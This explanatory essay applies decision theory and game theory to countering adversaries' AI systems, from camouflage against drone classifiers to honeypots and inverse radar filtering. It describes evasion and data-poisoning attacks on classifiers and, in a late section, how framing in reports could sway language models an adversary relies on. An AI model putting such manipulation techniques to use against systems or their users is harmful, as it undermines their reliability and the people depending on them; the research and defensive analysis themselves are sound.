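# Countering intelligence algorithms: decision theory and the choice of countermeasures

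## Intelligence algorithms, countermeasures and rules for choosing between them

An intelligence algorithm is a program that turns data about an opponent into detections, classifications, predictions or actions. Armies use such programs to find vehicles in drone footage, and companies use them to catch fraud. The opponent can try several countermeasures to make the program fail. How well each one works depends on how the program works and what its owners will change next, and the opponent seldom knows either for certain. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, both apply to choosing a countermeasure.

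One military example is the Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform described in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for CSIS, a Washington research centre. Its computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video for possible targets and mark each one with a yellow box, and human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. The platform also combines other sources, such as radar and intercepted signals; the version at US Central Command drew on 179 of them in 2024. The search is automated because there is too much imagery for people to review. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. A vehicle crew that wants to avoid notice therefore has to get past the software first, and may not have to get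 past an analyst at all.

A civilian example is a phishing detector that uses an image of a web page to detect whether the page is meant to steal passwords. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue by the US standards institute NIST of attacks on machine-learning systems, describes a commercial detector that combines several models and passes doubtful pages to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these pages, researchers found 100 that someone had altered to fool the models. The alterations were crude cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

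The phrase "countering intelligence algorithms" comes from Phillips and Pohl's *Countering Intelligence Algorithms* (2021), published in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They argue that agencies need the means to counter their rivals' use of AI, and that decision theory can serve as a catalogue for thinking about their own decisions and an adversary's. Most of the technical methods come from other fields, chiefly game theory, statistics and machine-learning security.

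### Which side of the algorithm the defender is on

Here, the defender is the party choosing a defence, and the adversary is the party whose algorithm or strategy the defender must reason about. Either party may own the algorithm.

Russian truck crews in Ukraine are defenders trying to evade an adversary's classifier (a program that sorts images into categories, such as "truck" and "not a truck"). In June 2026, Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* that Russian military vehicles had appeared in bold patterns resembling the "dazzle" paint of First World War ships. The patterns could hide them from Ukrainian drones that recognise targets with AI.

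In the opposite case, the defender owns the algorithm and the adversary looks for its weak points. The identity-checking company ID.me faced this problem when several US states used its face recognition service to protect unemployment benefits. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, in which people wore masks or presented deepfakes or other people's pictures. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later got fake driving licences past the service by wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

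The same reasoning applies to both cases, with the roles exchanged. A truck crew wants to know what the classifier does with stripes and how soon its owners will react, while ID.me wants to know what impostors will try once the wigs stop working. The terms can be confusing because writers on machine-learning security call whoever tries to fool the algorithm "the attacker". That label covers both the impostors, who are ID.me's adversary, and the truck crew, who are the defender in their own case.

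Knowledge of the algorithm matters to both sides. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing, though it may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case. A truck crew facing an enemy drone is usually worse off than a black-box attacker who can submit inputs, because the crew cannot send the drone a thousand trial pictures and see which ones it gets wrong.

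### Concealment, decoys, evasion and poisoning

A countermeasure is anything the defender builds or does to make the adversary's algorithm or strategy less effective. The simplest kind is concealment, which MITRE (2022), an American non-profit research organisation, defines as "protection from observation or surveillance". For example, a defender can conceal a truck under a net or in a shed.

US military doctrine defines a decoy as an imitation of a person, object or phenomenon meant to deceive surveillance devices or mislead the enemy's evaluation of the data they collect, according to Finabel (2025), a European body for cooperation between armies. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) gives the example of Russia, which since 2024 has sent unarmed foam and wooden drones along with its armed ones. Each unarmed drone carries a lens that makes its radar signature resemble an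 armed drone's closely enough for air defences to treat it as a threat.

Researchers in machine-learning security classify countermeasures by when they take effect. Evasion changes the input to a trained algorithm so that it errs, while poisoning changes the data the algorithm learns from, so that the error is built in before the algorithm enters service. Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, explain both with an imaginary classifier that learns to recognise enemy armoured vehicles. If its training pictures show tanks in desert colours, the enemy can evade it by repainting the tanks for woodland. The enemy can poison it by painting a red star on every vehicle it suspects is under surveillance while the classifier's builders are still collecting pictures, so that the classifier learns to identify enemy vehicles by the star. When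 war begins, the enemy removes the stars from its tanks and may even paint them on civilian cars.

Evasion requires control only over what the classifier receives while it is in operation, which anyone can exercise by painting their own truck. A poisoner has to reach the training data early, during peace or competition, for a benefit that comes in conflict. Starck and colleagues compare evasion to camouflage, and poisoning to the phantom army that the Allies created under General Patton before the Normandy landings to distort German analysis of where to defend.

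These terms overlap. Repainting a tank is concealment, and it is also evasion if a classifier analyzes images of the tank. Using a dummy tank that causes a false detection is also evasion by the definition above. If the adversary then labels a picture of the dummy as a real tank and trains a later classifier on it, the dummy has poisoned the training data.

### The same paint against different algorithms

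The striped trucks show why a defender cannot rank countermeasures without some idea of the algorithm behind the camera. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the lab's Todd Humphreys explains that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the images from which the classifier learned. The lab's later note, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), attributes the weakness to "brittleness", the dependence of many vision models on a few very specific features. Laboratory results are consistent with this. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) starts from ordinary camouflage colours and uses an optimiser to shift the shapes until detectors miss more of the people wearing the pattern. The patterns reduced detections across a range of current detectors and backgrounds,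 but the paper does not claim physical stealth, which would need trials with printed cloth on moving bodies.

All of that assumes the classifier doesn't change. Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to have "a brief shelf life", because the classifier's owners can retrain it on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. NIST's catalogue lists a more systematic version of this remedy, adversarial training, in which the owners generate deceptive examples themselves and train the model on them with the correct labels. It is one of the few defences that have remained effective against strong attacks, but it requires a lot of computation and usually somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

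Adding a second kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera, makes a vehicle harder to hide but not impossible to hide. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, citing the trade publication Defense Express, stated without qualification that a paint pattern would not affect thermal sensors. The expert comment in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) is more careful and seems the better account. It says that much depends on how the drone combines optical and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint itself reduces the vehicle's heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes that modern coatings and insulation can suppress thermal cues as well as visible ones, and combines several physical cues to make detection more robust.

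Decoys also become less effective over time, but perhaps in a different way. Maurin suggests that a false signature may exploit a "window of first exposure", but that a system will label it as a known fake once it has confirmed examples to learn from. Even a decoy that fails might use up some of the analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity. Maurin, whose company makes decoys, presents these effects on automated classifiers as hypotheses, not battlefield results.

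### Three decision rules on an invented table

Expert comment and image tests of this kind show the direction of an effect but not its size, so the following example and its numbers are invented. A defender has to move vehicles through an area that the adversary watches with an image classifier. The defender can paint the vehicles in camouflage tuned against the classifier, set out decoys, or restrict movement. The classifier may be fixed, regularly retrained, or combined with other sensors. Each payoff is a score out of 100 that counts both the vehicles that survive and the work they get done. Restricted movement scores 50 in every case, because vehicles that rarely leave shelter are hard to find by any method but deliver little.

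| Countermeasure | Fixed | Retrained | Other sensors | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned camouflage | 90 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Decoys | 65 | 55 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Restricted movement | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

**Expected utility** is the value of each outcome weighted by its probability and summed. For a countermeasure *a* and possible classifiers *s*, with probabilities *p* and payoffs *u*:

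EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

If the defender assigns a probability of 0.6 to the fixed classifier, 0.3 to the retrained one and 0.1 to the combination with other sensors, camouflage has an expected utility of 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 65. The expected utility is 59.5 for decoys and 50 for restricted movement, so the defender chooses camouflage.

**Maximin**, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, doesn't use probabilities. The defender chooses the row with the highest worst payoff, which here is restricted movement. This makes sense for someone who has no idea how likely the cases are, or who could not survive the bad one. But the rule ignores every payoff except the worst in each row. If camouflage scored 900 against a fixed classifier instead of 90, a defender following maximin would still restrict movement.

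**Minimax regret**, associated with another statistician, Leonard Savage, is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what the defender got and the best it could have got had it known which classifier it faced. The best payoffs in the three columns are 90, 55 and 50, so the regrets are 0, 25 and 30 for camouflage; 25, 0 and 10 for decoys; and 40, 5 and 0 for restricted movement. The defender should therefore choose decoys under this rule, because their largest regret is only 25. Oddly, the result depends on options the defender does not take. Without restricted movement on the list, the best payoff against other sensors would be 40 instead of 50, the largest regret for camouflage would drop to 25, and camouflage would tie with decoys.

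A defender can therefore justify any of the three countermeasures from this one table by choosing the decision rule. The defender's beliefs affect the choice as much. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the expected utility of camouflage falls to 45, restricted movement stays at 50 and decoys come to 53.5, so decoys become the choice under this rule too.

Camouflage beats decoys when 25 times the probability of a fixed classifier exceeds 25 times the probability of a retrained one plus 20 times the probability of other sensors. The choice between them therefore switches when the probability of a fixed classifier is between 4/9 and 1/2, depending on how the remaining probability is divided. If the probability of other sensors is above 0.6, restricted movement is best however the rest is divided. The choice depends on the defender's beliefs about the adversary's algorithm as well as on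 the decision rule, so a defender whose beliefs are near one of these thresholds has reason to pay for better information about the classifier before buying camouflage.

### When the adversary chooses too

The probability that a classifier will be retrained depends partly on the defender's choice of countermeasure, because its owners may well retrain it if the defender puts stripes on a truck. The calculation so far ignores this and treats the classifier's probabilities as independent of the defender's choice, like those of the weather.

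Game theory handles this by giving the adversary choices and payoffs too. A best response is the choice that has the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other side. In the table, camouflage is the best response to a fixed classifier, decoys to a retrained one and restricted movement to other sensors. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

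If the adversary gains exactly what the defender loses, and extra sensors cost nothing, then using other sensors is at least as good for the adversary as any other option in every row. The defender's best response is restricted movement, which gives an equilibrium result of 50. Maximin gave the same answer because, when interests are exactly opposed, planning for the worst case is the same as planning for a clever adversary.

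Costs break that agreement. Let retraining cost the adversary 15 points and other sensors 30 (again invented), and let its score be 100 minus the defender's payoff minus the cost:

| Adversary's score against | Keep fixed | Retrain | Add sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned camouflage | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| Decoys | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Restricted movement | 50 | 35 | 20 |

Now no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender uses camouflage, the adversary retrains its classifier, and the defender then prefers decoys. If the defender uses decoys, the adversary saves its money by keeping the old classifier, and the defender then prefers camouflage again. In equilibrium, each side uses a mixed strategy, choosing at random in proportions that leave the other nothing to gain by switching. Here the defender uses camouflage one time in ten and decoys otherwise, the adversary retrains half the time, and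 the defender averages 60.

The defender can do better by committing to a strategy first and letting the adversary see it. The Stackelberg value is the payoff a player can secure this way when the other side plays its best response. If the defender commits to decoys, the adversary's best response is not to retrain the classifier, and the defender gets 65. Using camouflage just under one time in ten raises that to almost 67.5, because the adversary still does slightly better by not retraining.

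The commitment to decoys works only if the adversary believes it. Once the classifier stays fixed, the defender would get 90 by switching to camouflage, so an adversary that expects the switch will retrain. The defender also has to be right about how much retraining lowers the adversary's payoff. If the reduction is 5 points rather than 15, the adversary retrains even against decoys, and the defender gets 55 instead of 65.

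## The people who design the algorithms, and what a defender can wrongly assume about them

The last example used invented scores for the adversary. A real defender has to estimate what the adversary values, what it can build and what it has overlooked. The people who built the algorithm are one source of clues. People chose the pictures a vehicle classifier learned from, labelled them, and decided how many false alarms to accept for each truck found.

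The decision theory that Phillips and Pohl recommended in 2021 includes behavioural economics, the study of how people's choices depart from those that maximise expected utility. In *Information, Uncertainty & Espionage* (2022), they discussed two weaknesses of machine learning that Kegelmeyer had described in the magazine of the US National Security Agency. The first is that the test data may resemble the training data too closely, which makes a program look more accurate than it is. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of desert-coloured tanks will score well if the test pictures also show desert-coloured tanks. The second is bad "ground truth", the labels that a program learns to reproduce. If one analyst sorts documents by topic and a colleague would have sorted them differently, the program copies the first analyst's judgement. Phillips and Pohl argue that engineers present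 both weaknesses as technical faults when they are human decisions, which a defender can try to anticipate.

### How a designer fixes the problem

Their main example comes from finance. In the early 1950s Harry Markowitz, an economist who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, devised an algorithm for choosing investments. He reduced every possible portfolio to two numbers: its expected return, and its variance, which measures how widely the return may swing around that expectation. If *w*ᵢ is the share of the money in investment *i*, μᵢ is that investment's expected return and σᵢⱼ is the covariance of investments *i* and *j* (how far they rise and fall together), then:

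Expected return = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ μᵢ

Variance = Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ *w*ⱼ σᵢⱼ

For each level of expected return, the algorithm finds the portfolio with the lowest variance. Anything that changes neither the expected return nor the variance cannot affect the result. Suppose one investment is equally likely to gain or lose 10, and another has a 90% chance of gaining 3⅓ and a 10% chance of losing 30. Both have an expected return of zero and a variance of 100. If neither moves with the rest of the portfolio, the algorithm treats them as equivalent, even though a small firm might survive a loss of 10 but not 30.

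A defender can look for the same kind of gap in a surveillance program. If the designers summarised each vehicle by its shape and speed, a convoy with an ordinary shape and speed can change its cargo without changing its score. Phillips and Pohl cite similar advice for financial traders, who cannot outpace a computer but can drop the habits that a rival's program exploits.

Phillips and Pohl trace Markowitz's two numbers to his work at RAND and to associates such as George Dantzig, a pioneer of optimisation, who helped him turn the choice of investments into a problem a computer could solve. A defender who knows which tools an adversary's engineers learned to use may be able to guess how they simplified their problem.

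Knowing the designers helps a defender less when the program learns for itself. Google built a system to steer an unmanned balloon from Puerto Rico to Peru, and its staff kept correcting the balloon when it veered off course. They later found that the system had learned to tack, zigzagging into and out of the wind as a sailing boat does. Nobody had programmed it to do that, so even a defender who knew everything about the engineers could have failed to predict it.

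### Designers' habits and mirror-imaging

Phillips and Pohl suggest that two mental shortcuts, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, may influence a designer's choice of method. Under the availability heuristic, people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A designer who has just solved one problem with an image classifier may choose one again for the next problem. Under the representativeness heuristic, people judge by resemblance. A designer might treat tracking smugglers' boats as a kind of traffic forecasting because both involve vehicles on routes, even though smugglers, unlike commuters, may change their routes to avoid being predicted.

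That is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from general research on heuristics, not from a study of people who design intelligence algorithms. A defender would also need to know which example came to a particular designer's mind to make much use of it. The designer's published papers and previous projects probably show that better than psychology does.

C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion piece in the American defence press, proposes using Conway's law to find exploitable flaws. According to this law, organisations tend to build systems whose structure copies their own lines of communication. For example, if separate offices run the radar and the cameras, the program that combines the two may be weakest where the offices have to exchange data. The piece also recommends exploiting the biases of an adversary's leaders.

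Phillips and Pohl's warning about the defender's own thinking seems to me the more useful part, or at least the part a defender can act on immediately.

Mirror-imaging means assuming that an adversary shares one's own view of a problem. It is a common explanation for why Western intelligence agencies failed to anticipate Soviet decisions, including the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. In the modern version, an agency's algorithm designers assume that a rival's designers share their view of a problem.

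Suppose a defender's engineers would use an image classifier to find trucks and would take months to retrain it. They may then put a probability of 0.6 on the adversary's classifier being fixed, as in the earlier table, and choose camouflage. If the adversary's engineers retrain every week, camouflage scores 30 instead of 90. As a precaution, the defender can ask a team with a different background to design its own detector before anyone settles on the probabilities.

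Phillips and Pohl think there are severe limits to how well anyone can forecast another party's decisions. Blaming a bad forecast on mirror-imaging may therefore be too optimistic, because it suggests that a more careful analyst would have got it right.

### When nobody has the full list

To calculate expected utility, a defender needs a list of options and a list of outcomes, with probabilities that sum to one. Behavioural economists describe differently how people weigh the items, but they still assume the lists. Phillips and Pohl object that intelligence work often starts before anyone has such lists. They draw on the Austrian school of economics, which distinguishes searching for something known to exist from discovering something that nobody had thought to look for.

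The hunt for Osama bin Laden fits the standard theory fairly well because everyone could state the question, which was whether he was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. In spring 2011 President Obama's advisers put the chance at anything from 30 to 95 per cent.

Clyde Conrad's case was harder. Conrad was a spy serving as a non-commissioned officer in the US Army's 8th Infantry Division in West Germany. In the late 1970s the CIA's sources behind the Iron Curtain began to report that the Hungarians had an agent in the US Army. Army investigators decided to look for a non-commissioned officer, because commissioned officers rotated out of Germany too quickly to have spied for so long. The spy must also have had continuous access to the documents that were turning up in Hungary, and might have Hungarian relatives. Some 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers had served in posts with such access. The investigators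 had few automated records, and a surname like O'Brien would not have revealed that a soldier's mother was Hungarian.

Phillips and Pohl accept that standard theory can handle the final search through the records, which resembles the economist Martin Weitzman's problem of deciding which closed box to open next. They object to applying the theory to the earlier years, when there were only vague reports and, before that, nothing. Someone had to recognise the problem before anyone could assign probabilities to its solutions.

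For such situations they turn to "potential surprise", a measure that the economist G.L.S. Shackle proposed in place of probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks that rain, sun, fog, snow and hail are all perfectly possible tomorrow. A probability of 0.5 for rain leaves only 0.5 for the other four to share. Under Shackle's measure, the forecaster instead rates how surprising each would be, from zero for "perfectly possible" to a maximum for "impossible". All five can score zero, and the forecaster can add a sixth possibility without changing the other scores. The only constraint is that at least one of an event and its opposite must score zero.

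A defender could apply this scale to the earlier table. It might find a fixed or a retrained classifier unsurprising and other sensors somewhat surprising, and it could add "something else" without revising those judgements. One way to choose a countermeasure is then to ignore everything above a certain level of surprise and apply maximin to the rest. If the defender ignores other sensors, the worst payoffs are 30 for camouflage, 55 for decoys and 50 for restricted movement, so it chooses decoys. If it includes other sensors, it chooses restricted movement. The choice depends on the cut-off, and potential surprise gives the defender no way to set it.

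Phillips and Pohl also offer a procedure, taken from work on entrepreneurs by Packard and colleagues. A decision-maker can start from a problem, ask what solving it would be worth and then look for a solution. An agency whose agents' false identities no longer survive computer checks might do this. Or it can start from its resources and ask what it could achieve with them, as an army with a warehouse full of foam and paint might. The procedure is useful for listing options, but not for choosing among them.

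Simple rules can also work without a full list of outcomes. *Psychological AI*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, describes a flu forecast based on people's tendency to rely on the most recent information. The forecast was substantially better than that of Google Flu Trends, which used big-data algorithms. But an adversary, unlike the flu, can change course in response to a forecast, so a defender who likewise assumes that the adversary will do next month what it did last month may be wrong.

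Bayesian statisticians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, have a reply to Phillips and Pohl. The defender can add "something not on the list" to the table and give it a probability, *q*, while scaling down the others. With the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, camouflage led decoys by 5.5 points. Even if decoys would score 100 and camouflage zero in the unlisted case, camouflage keeps its lead as long as:

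5.5 × (1 − *q*) > 100 × *q*

This holds for any *q* up to about 0.05, so the defender does not need to describe the unlisted case as long as it is confident that *q* is below that level.

Above that level the reply is harder to use, because the defender has to guess payoffs for something it cannot describe. New evidence may not help much, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each possibility, and nobody can say how likely a puzzling radar signal would be if the adversary had "something else". The extra column also covers only the adversary's unknown options, so the table still omits any countermeasure the defender has not thought of.

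Conrad's case partly supports both sides. A counterintelligence officer in 1975 could have estimated the probability that the Army had an undiscovered spy, since armies had had spies before. But the officer could not have used that estimate to narrow the search to sergeants with access to particular documents. Investigators had to work out that profile from the reports.

### An adversary that usually picks the better option

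Even with a complete list, a defender can go wrong by assuming that the adversary always picks the best option on it. Quantal response, a model that the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published in 1995, relaxes this assumption. The adversary chooses better options more often, but not always. If option *j* is worth *U*(*j*) to the adversary, the probability that it chooses *j* is:

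P(*j*) = exp(λ × *U*(*j*)) / Σₖ exp(λ × *U*(*k*))

The sum runs over all the adversary's options. The parameter λ measures how closely the adversary follows its own interests. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows without limit its choice approaches the best response.

In the earlier example, a defender that commits to decoys leaves the adversary with a score of 35 for keeping its classifier fixed, and 30 for either retraining it or adding sensors. Quantal response then predicts the following:

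| λ | Keep fixed | Retrain | Add sensors | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 53.3 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 27% | 27% | 55.4 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 7% | 7% | 62.5 |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 65 |

The value of λ depends on the scale of the payoffs. Dividing every payoff by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten, so a defender cannot reuse an estimate of λ from one game in another with a different scale.

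Small mistakes matter most when the adversary's options are nearly equal. Earlier, the defender raised its payoff to almost 67.5 by using camouflage just under one time in ten, which made not retraining only slightly better for the adversary than retraining. An adversary that chose evenly between two options this close would retrain half the time. The defender would then average about 60, less than the 65 it expected from decoys alone.

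Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, found the same weakness in simulations of a computer network defended with honeypots, which are decoy machines that trap intruders. The standard plan left the attacker with several equally attractive targets, on the assumption that the attacker would pick the one that suited the defender best. A quantal attacker spread its attacks evenly across them. On a 16-machine network, the defender lost about half a point as a result under one scoring of the machines' vulnerabilities, and about 17 points under another. Plans based on quantal response did better than the standard plan in all 144 combinations of game, assumed λ and true λ, but slightly worse against attackers that concentrated on a single best target.

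Those attackers were formulas, and people are harder to predict. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, used an online game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Each player saw the reward and penalty at every target and the chance that one of three guards would be there, then picked a target to attack. Plain quantal response fitted the players' choices in only 8 per cent of 100 sets of payoffs. The researchers raised this to 51 per cent by replacing expected value with a weighted sum:

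*Û* = −9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

Penalties are negative numbers. This method does not calculate an expected value, which requires multiplying the reward by the chance of getting it, but players may well have used a rule of thumb like it. The improved model still failed to fit about half the time.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The experts' estimated λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for online workers, so they were somewhat closer to perfect rationality. Even so, in all 22 sets of payoffs, a defence based on the weighted sum beat one that assumed perfect rationality, and the difference was statistically significant in 19.

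In later experiments on poaching, reviewed in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2016), the weighted sum gave a positive weight to the chance of a guard, as if guards attracted poachers. Researchers corrected this by allowing for how players misjudge probabilities. According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The players did the opposite, so a defender who relied on the textbook account would have got the direction of the bias wrong.

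The US Coast Guard was the first to use quantal response in the field, when it began scheduling harbour patrols in Boston with it in April 2011. In *PROTECT*, An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) report that their model attacker chose almost at random when λ was 0.5 and concentrated on a single target when it was 4. They settled on 1.5, which gave the best average result across that range. Before the change, patrols were scarce on one day of the week and peaked on another. The new schedule removed the scarce day, and a Coast Guard team playing terrorists judged that deterrence had improved. But other randomised schedules could also have removed the weekly pattern, and the crews received better guidance at the same time, so the trial did not show whether attackers behave as quantal response predicts.

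### When the decision-maker is an AI

An adversary may also leave some decisions to a language model, for example by having it interpret reports or recommend actions. A defender cannot safely assume that such a model has human biases just because it learned from human writing, or that it has none just because it is a machine. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 language models for eight biases, including availability and representativeness. Across more than 2.8 million responses, the models' answers were consistent with a bias in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of cases.

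People tend to prefer a sure result when a question describes the outcomes as lives saved, and to gamble when it describes the same outcomes as lives lost. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found this effect in all six models they tested. Without further information, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. Letting them read two cards of details narrowed the gap in every model. With four cards, however, the gap in GPT-4o-mini was 66 points, up from 60 with no cards. These are older models, and the researchers asked them to answer without a reasoning step. The researchers also cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues in which the wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models.

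Some of the models' biases may come from copying people without understanding why they acted as they did. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, which are also older models, about two currencies of equal value. They added that people preferred 12 units of one to 11 units of the other, which shows only that people like more money. The models still favoured the currency that people had picked. In another experiment, the models' loss aversion rose and fell with the level reported in a scientific paper, even though the paper called it a bias. That result is less convincing, because the researchers told the models to use only the information provided.

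*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use directly. In one classic problem, the model must judge whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The combination can never be more likely than the job alone. Jev got this right in all 500 responses, but got a reworded version wrong in all 500, with an average confidence above 94 per cent. Across 30 such problems, it broke the rule in 54 per cent of responses.

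Jev's choices hardly changed between gain and loss wording, but its probabilities did. The loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by 34 points on average in the original scenario, but lowered it by about 11 points in an edited one. A defender hoping to influence such a system through the wording of a report would therefore have to test that system to find out even which direction the effect would go.

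## Inferring an adversary's algorithm from what it does

A defender who cannot test an adversary's system may still be able to watch it work. A tracking radar points its beam where its software estimates a drone to be, so a drone that can detect the beam can infer something about that estimate. Engineers call this inverse filtering. A filter is a program that turns noisy measurements into a running estimate, and an inverse filter infers that estimate from the adversary's actions. Unlike a forecast from prior beliefs alone, inverse filtering requires observing those actions.

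Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy (2019), in *How to Calibrate your Adversary's Capabilities?*, set out a model that later researchers have extended. It repeats four steps at each moment *k*:

1. The defender is in some state *x*ₖ, such as a drone's position and speed. The next state depends on the present one, with probabilities *P*.
2. The adversary's sensor takes a noisy reading *y*ₖ of that state. The probabilities *B* of each reading in each state describe how good the sensor is.
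3. The adversary's filter uses Bayes' rule to combine the reading with its previous belief. The new belief, πₖ, is a probability for each state the defender might be in.
4. The adversary acts on the belief, and the defender sees the action with some noise, as *a*ₖ. The probabilities *G* link each belief to the actions the defender might see.

The defender knows its own states and the actions it has seen the adversary take, but not the adversary's readings or beliefs. An ordinary tracker, by contrast, knows the readings and estimates the state. The same model covers jamming, where the belief is the radar's, about whether someone is jamming it, and teaching, where an instructor uses exam answers to estimate what a pupil knows.

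Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy use the model to estimate the adversary's belief, work out how accurately two sides can locate something by watching each other, estimate the quality of the adversary's sensor, and choose movements that reveal that quality.

### Estimating the adversary's belief

The inverse filter keeps a probability for every belief the adversary might hold. To update these probabilities, the defender works out, for each pair of possible old and new beliefs, which sensor reading would have led from the old to the new, and calculates how likely that reading was given where the defender really was. Adding these up over the old beliefs gives a prediction for each new belief. The defender multiplies each prediction by the probability of the observed action under that belief, then rescales the results to sum to one.

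This becomes simple arithmetic when the adversary uses a Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking something that moves in a roughly linear way with bell-shaped noise. Suppose that the defender moves along a line, the adversary expects it on average to stay put, and the reading is the true position plus noise *v* with variance *R*. The adversary's estimate *x̂* then changes like this:

*x̂*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − ψ) × *x̂*ₖ + ψ × (*x*ₖ₊₁ + *v*)

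The gain, ψ, is the weight the filter puts on the new reading. Let *m* be the defender's estimate of *x̂*, and *S* the variance of that estimate. Before seeing the next action, the defender predicts:

*m*′ = (1 − ψ) × *m* + ψ × *x*

*S*′ = (1 − ψ)² × *S* + ψ² × *R*

If the adversary aims at its own estimate, and the defender sees the aim *a* with noise of variance σ², the defender corrects the prediction:

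*g* = *S*′ / (*S*′ + σ²)

new *m* = *m*′ + *g* × (*a* − *m*′)

new *S* = (1 − *g*) × *S*′

For example, suppose the defender is at 10 and knows that the adversary's last estimate was 6. The adversary's gain is 0.5 and its sensor variance is 4. The defender predicts a new estimate of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, with a variance of 0.25 × 4 = 1. It then sees the adversary aim at 9, with a noise variance of 1. The defender's own gain *g* is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so its estimate moves halfway from 8 to 9, to 8.5, with a variance of 0.5. The adversary therefore probably places the defender 1.5 short of its true position.

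The defender can now predict roughly where the adversary will aim next. If the defender moves to 12 and the adversary's gain stays the same, the adversary's next estimate should be about 0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5 × 12 = 10.25, with a variance of 1.125.

Unlike these equations, the update printed in the 2019 paper leaves out the term for the defender's own position, so it would give 3.5 in the example instead of 8.5. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, Pattanayak and colleagues, 2020) restores the term. Both papers also print the noise term as ψ² without *R*, which is correct only when the sensor variance is 1.

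An inverse Kalman filter takes about as much computing as the adversary's own filter. An exact inverse filter takes much more computing for a hidden Markov model, in which the defender is in one of a fixed number of places and the sensor gives one of a fixed number of readings. With *Y* possible readings, the adversary could hold any of *Y*ᵏ beliefs after *k* steps, and the exact inverse filter must track them all. With ten possible readings, there are ten billion such beliefs after ten steps.

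Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy's alternative is a particle filter, which simulates a manageable number of adversaries. Each one draws a reading that the real sensor might have taken at the defender's true position and updates its belief. The program gives more weight to those whose beliefs would explain the action the defender saw. It then drops the unlikely ones and copies the likely ones.

### Two sides watching each other

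A defender that knows its own position has an advantage over the adversary. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy consider a stationary defender whose position the adversary estimates from repeated readings. If the sensor variance is 1, the adversary's estimate has a variance of 1/*k* after *k* readings. The defender's estimate of the adversary's estimate always has a smaller variance, because the defender already knows the position the adversary is trying to estimate.

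The advantage disappears if neither side knows the answer. Suppose both are trying to judge how threatening an unidentified drone is. They take turns measuring it, and each also learns from a noisy view of what the other does. After a large number of turns *k*, the variance of each side's estimate is 2/*k*, so each side needs twice as many turns as an observer who measured the drone every turn.

This happens because a confident side barely changes its estimate after another measurement, and the noise in the other side's view hides the change. In the long run, each side learns almost entirely from its own measurements, which it takes every other turn. Any nonzero amount of noise leads to this long-run result, but without noise the variance returns to 1/*k*.

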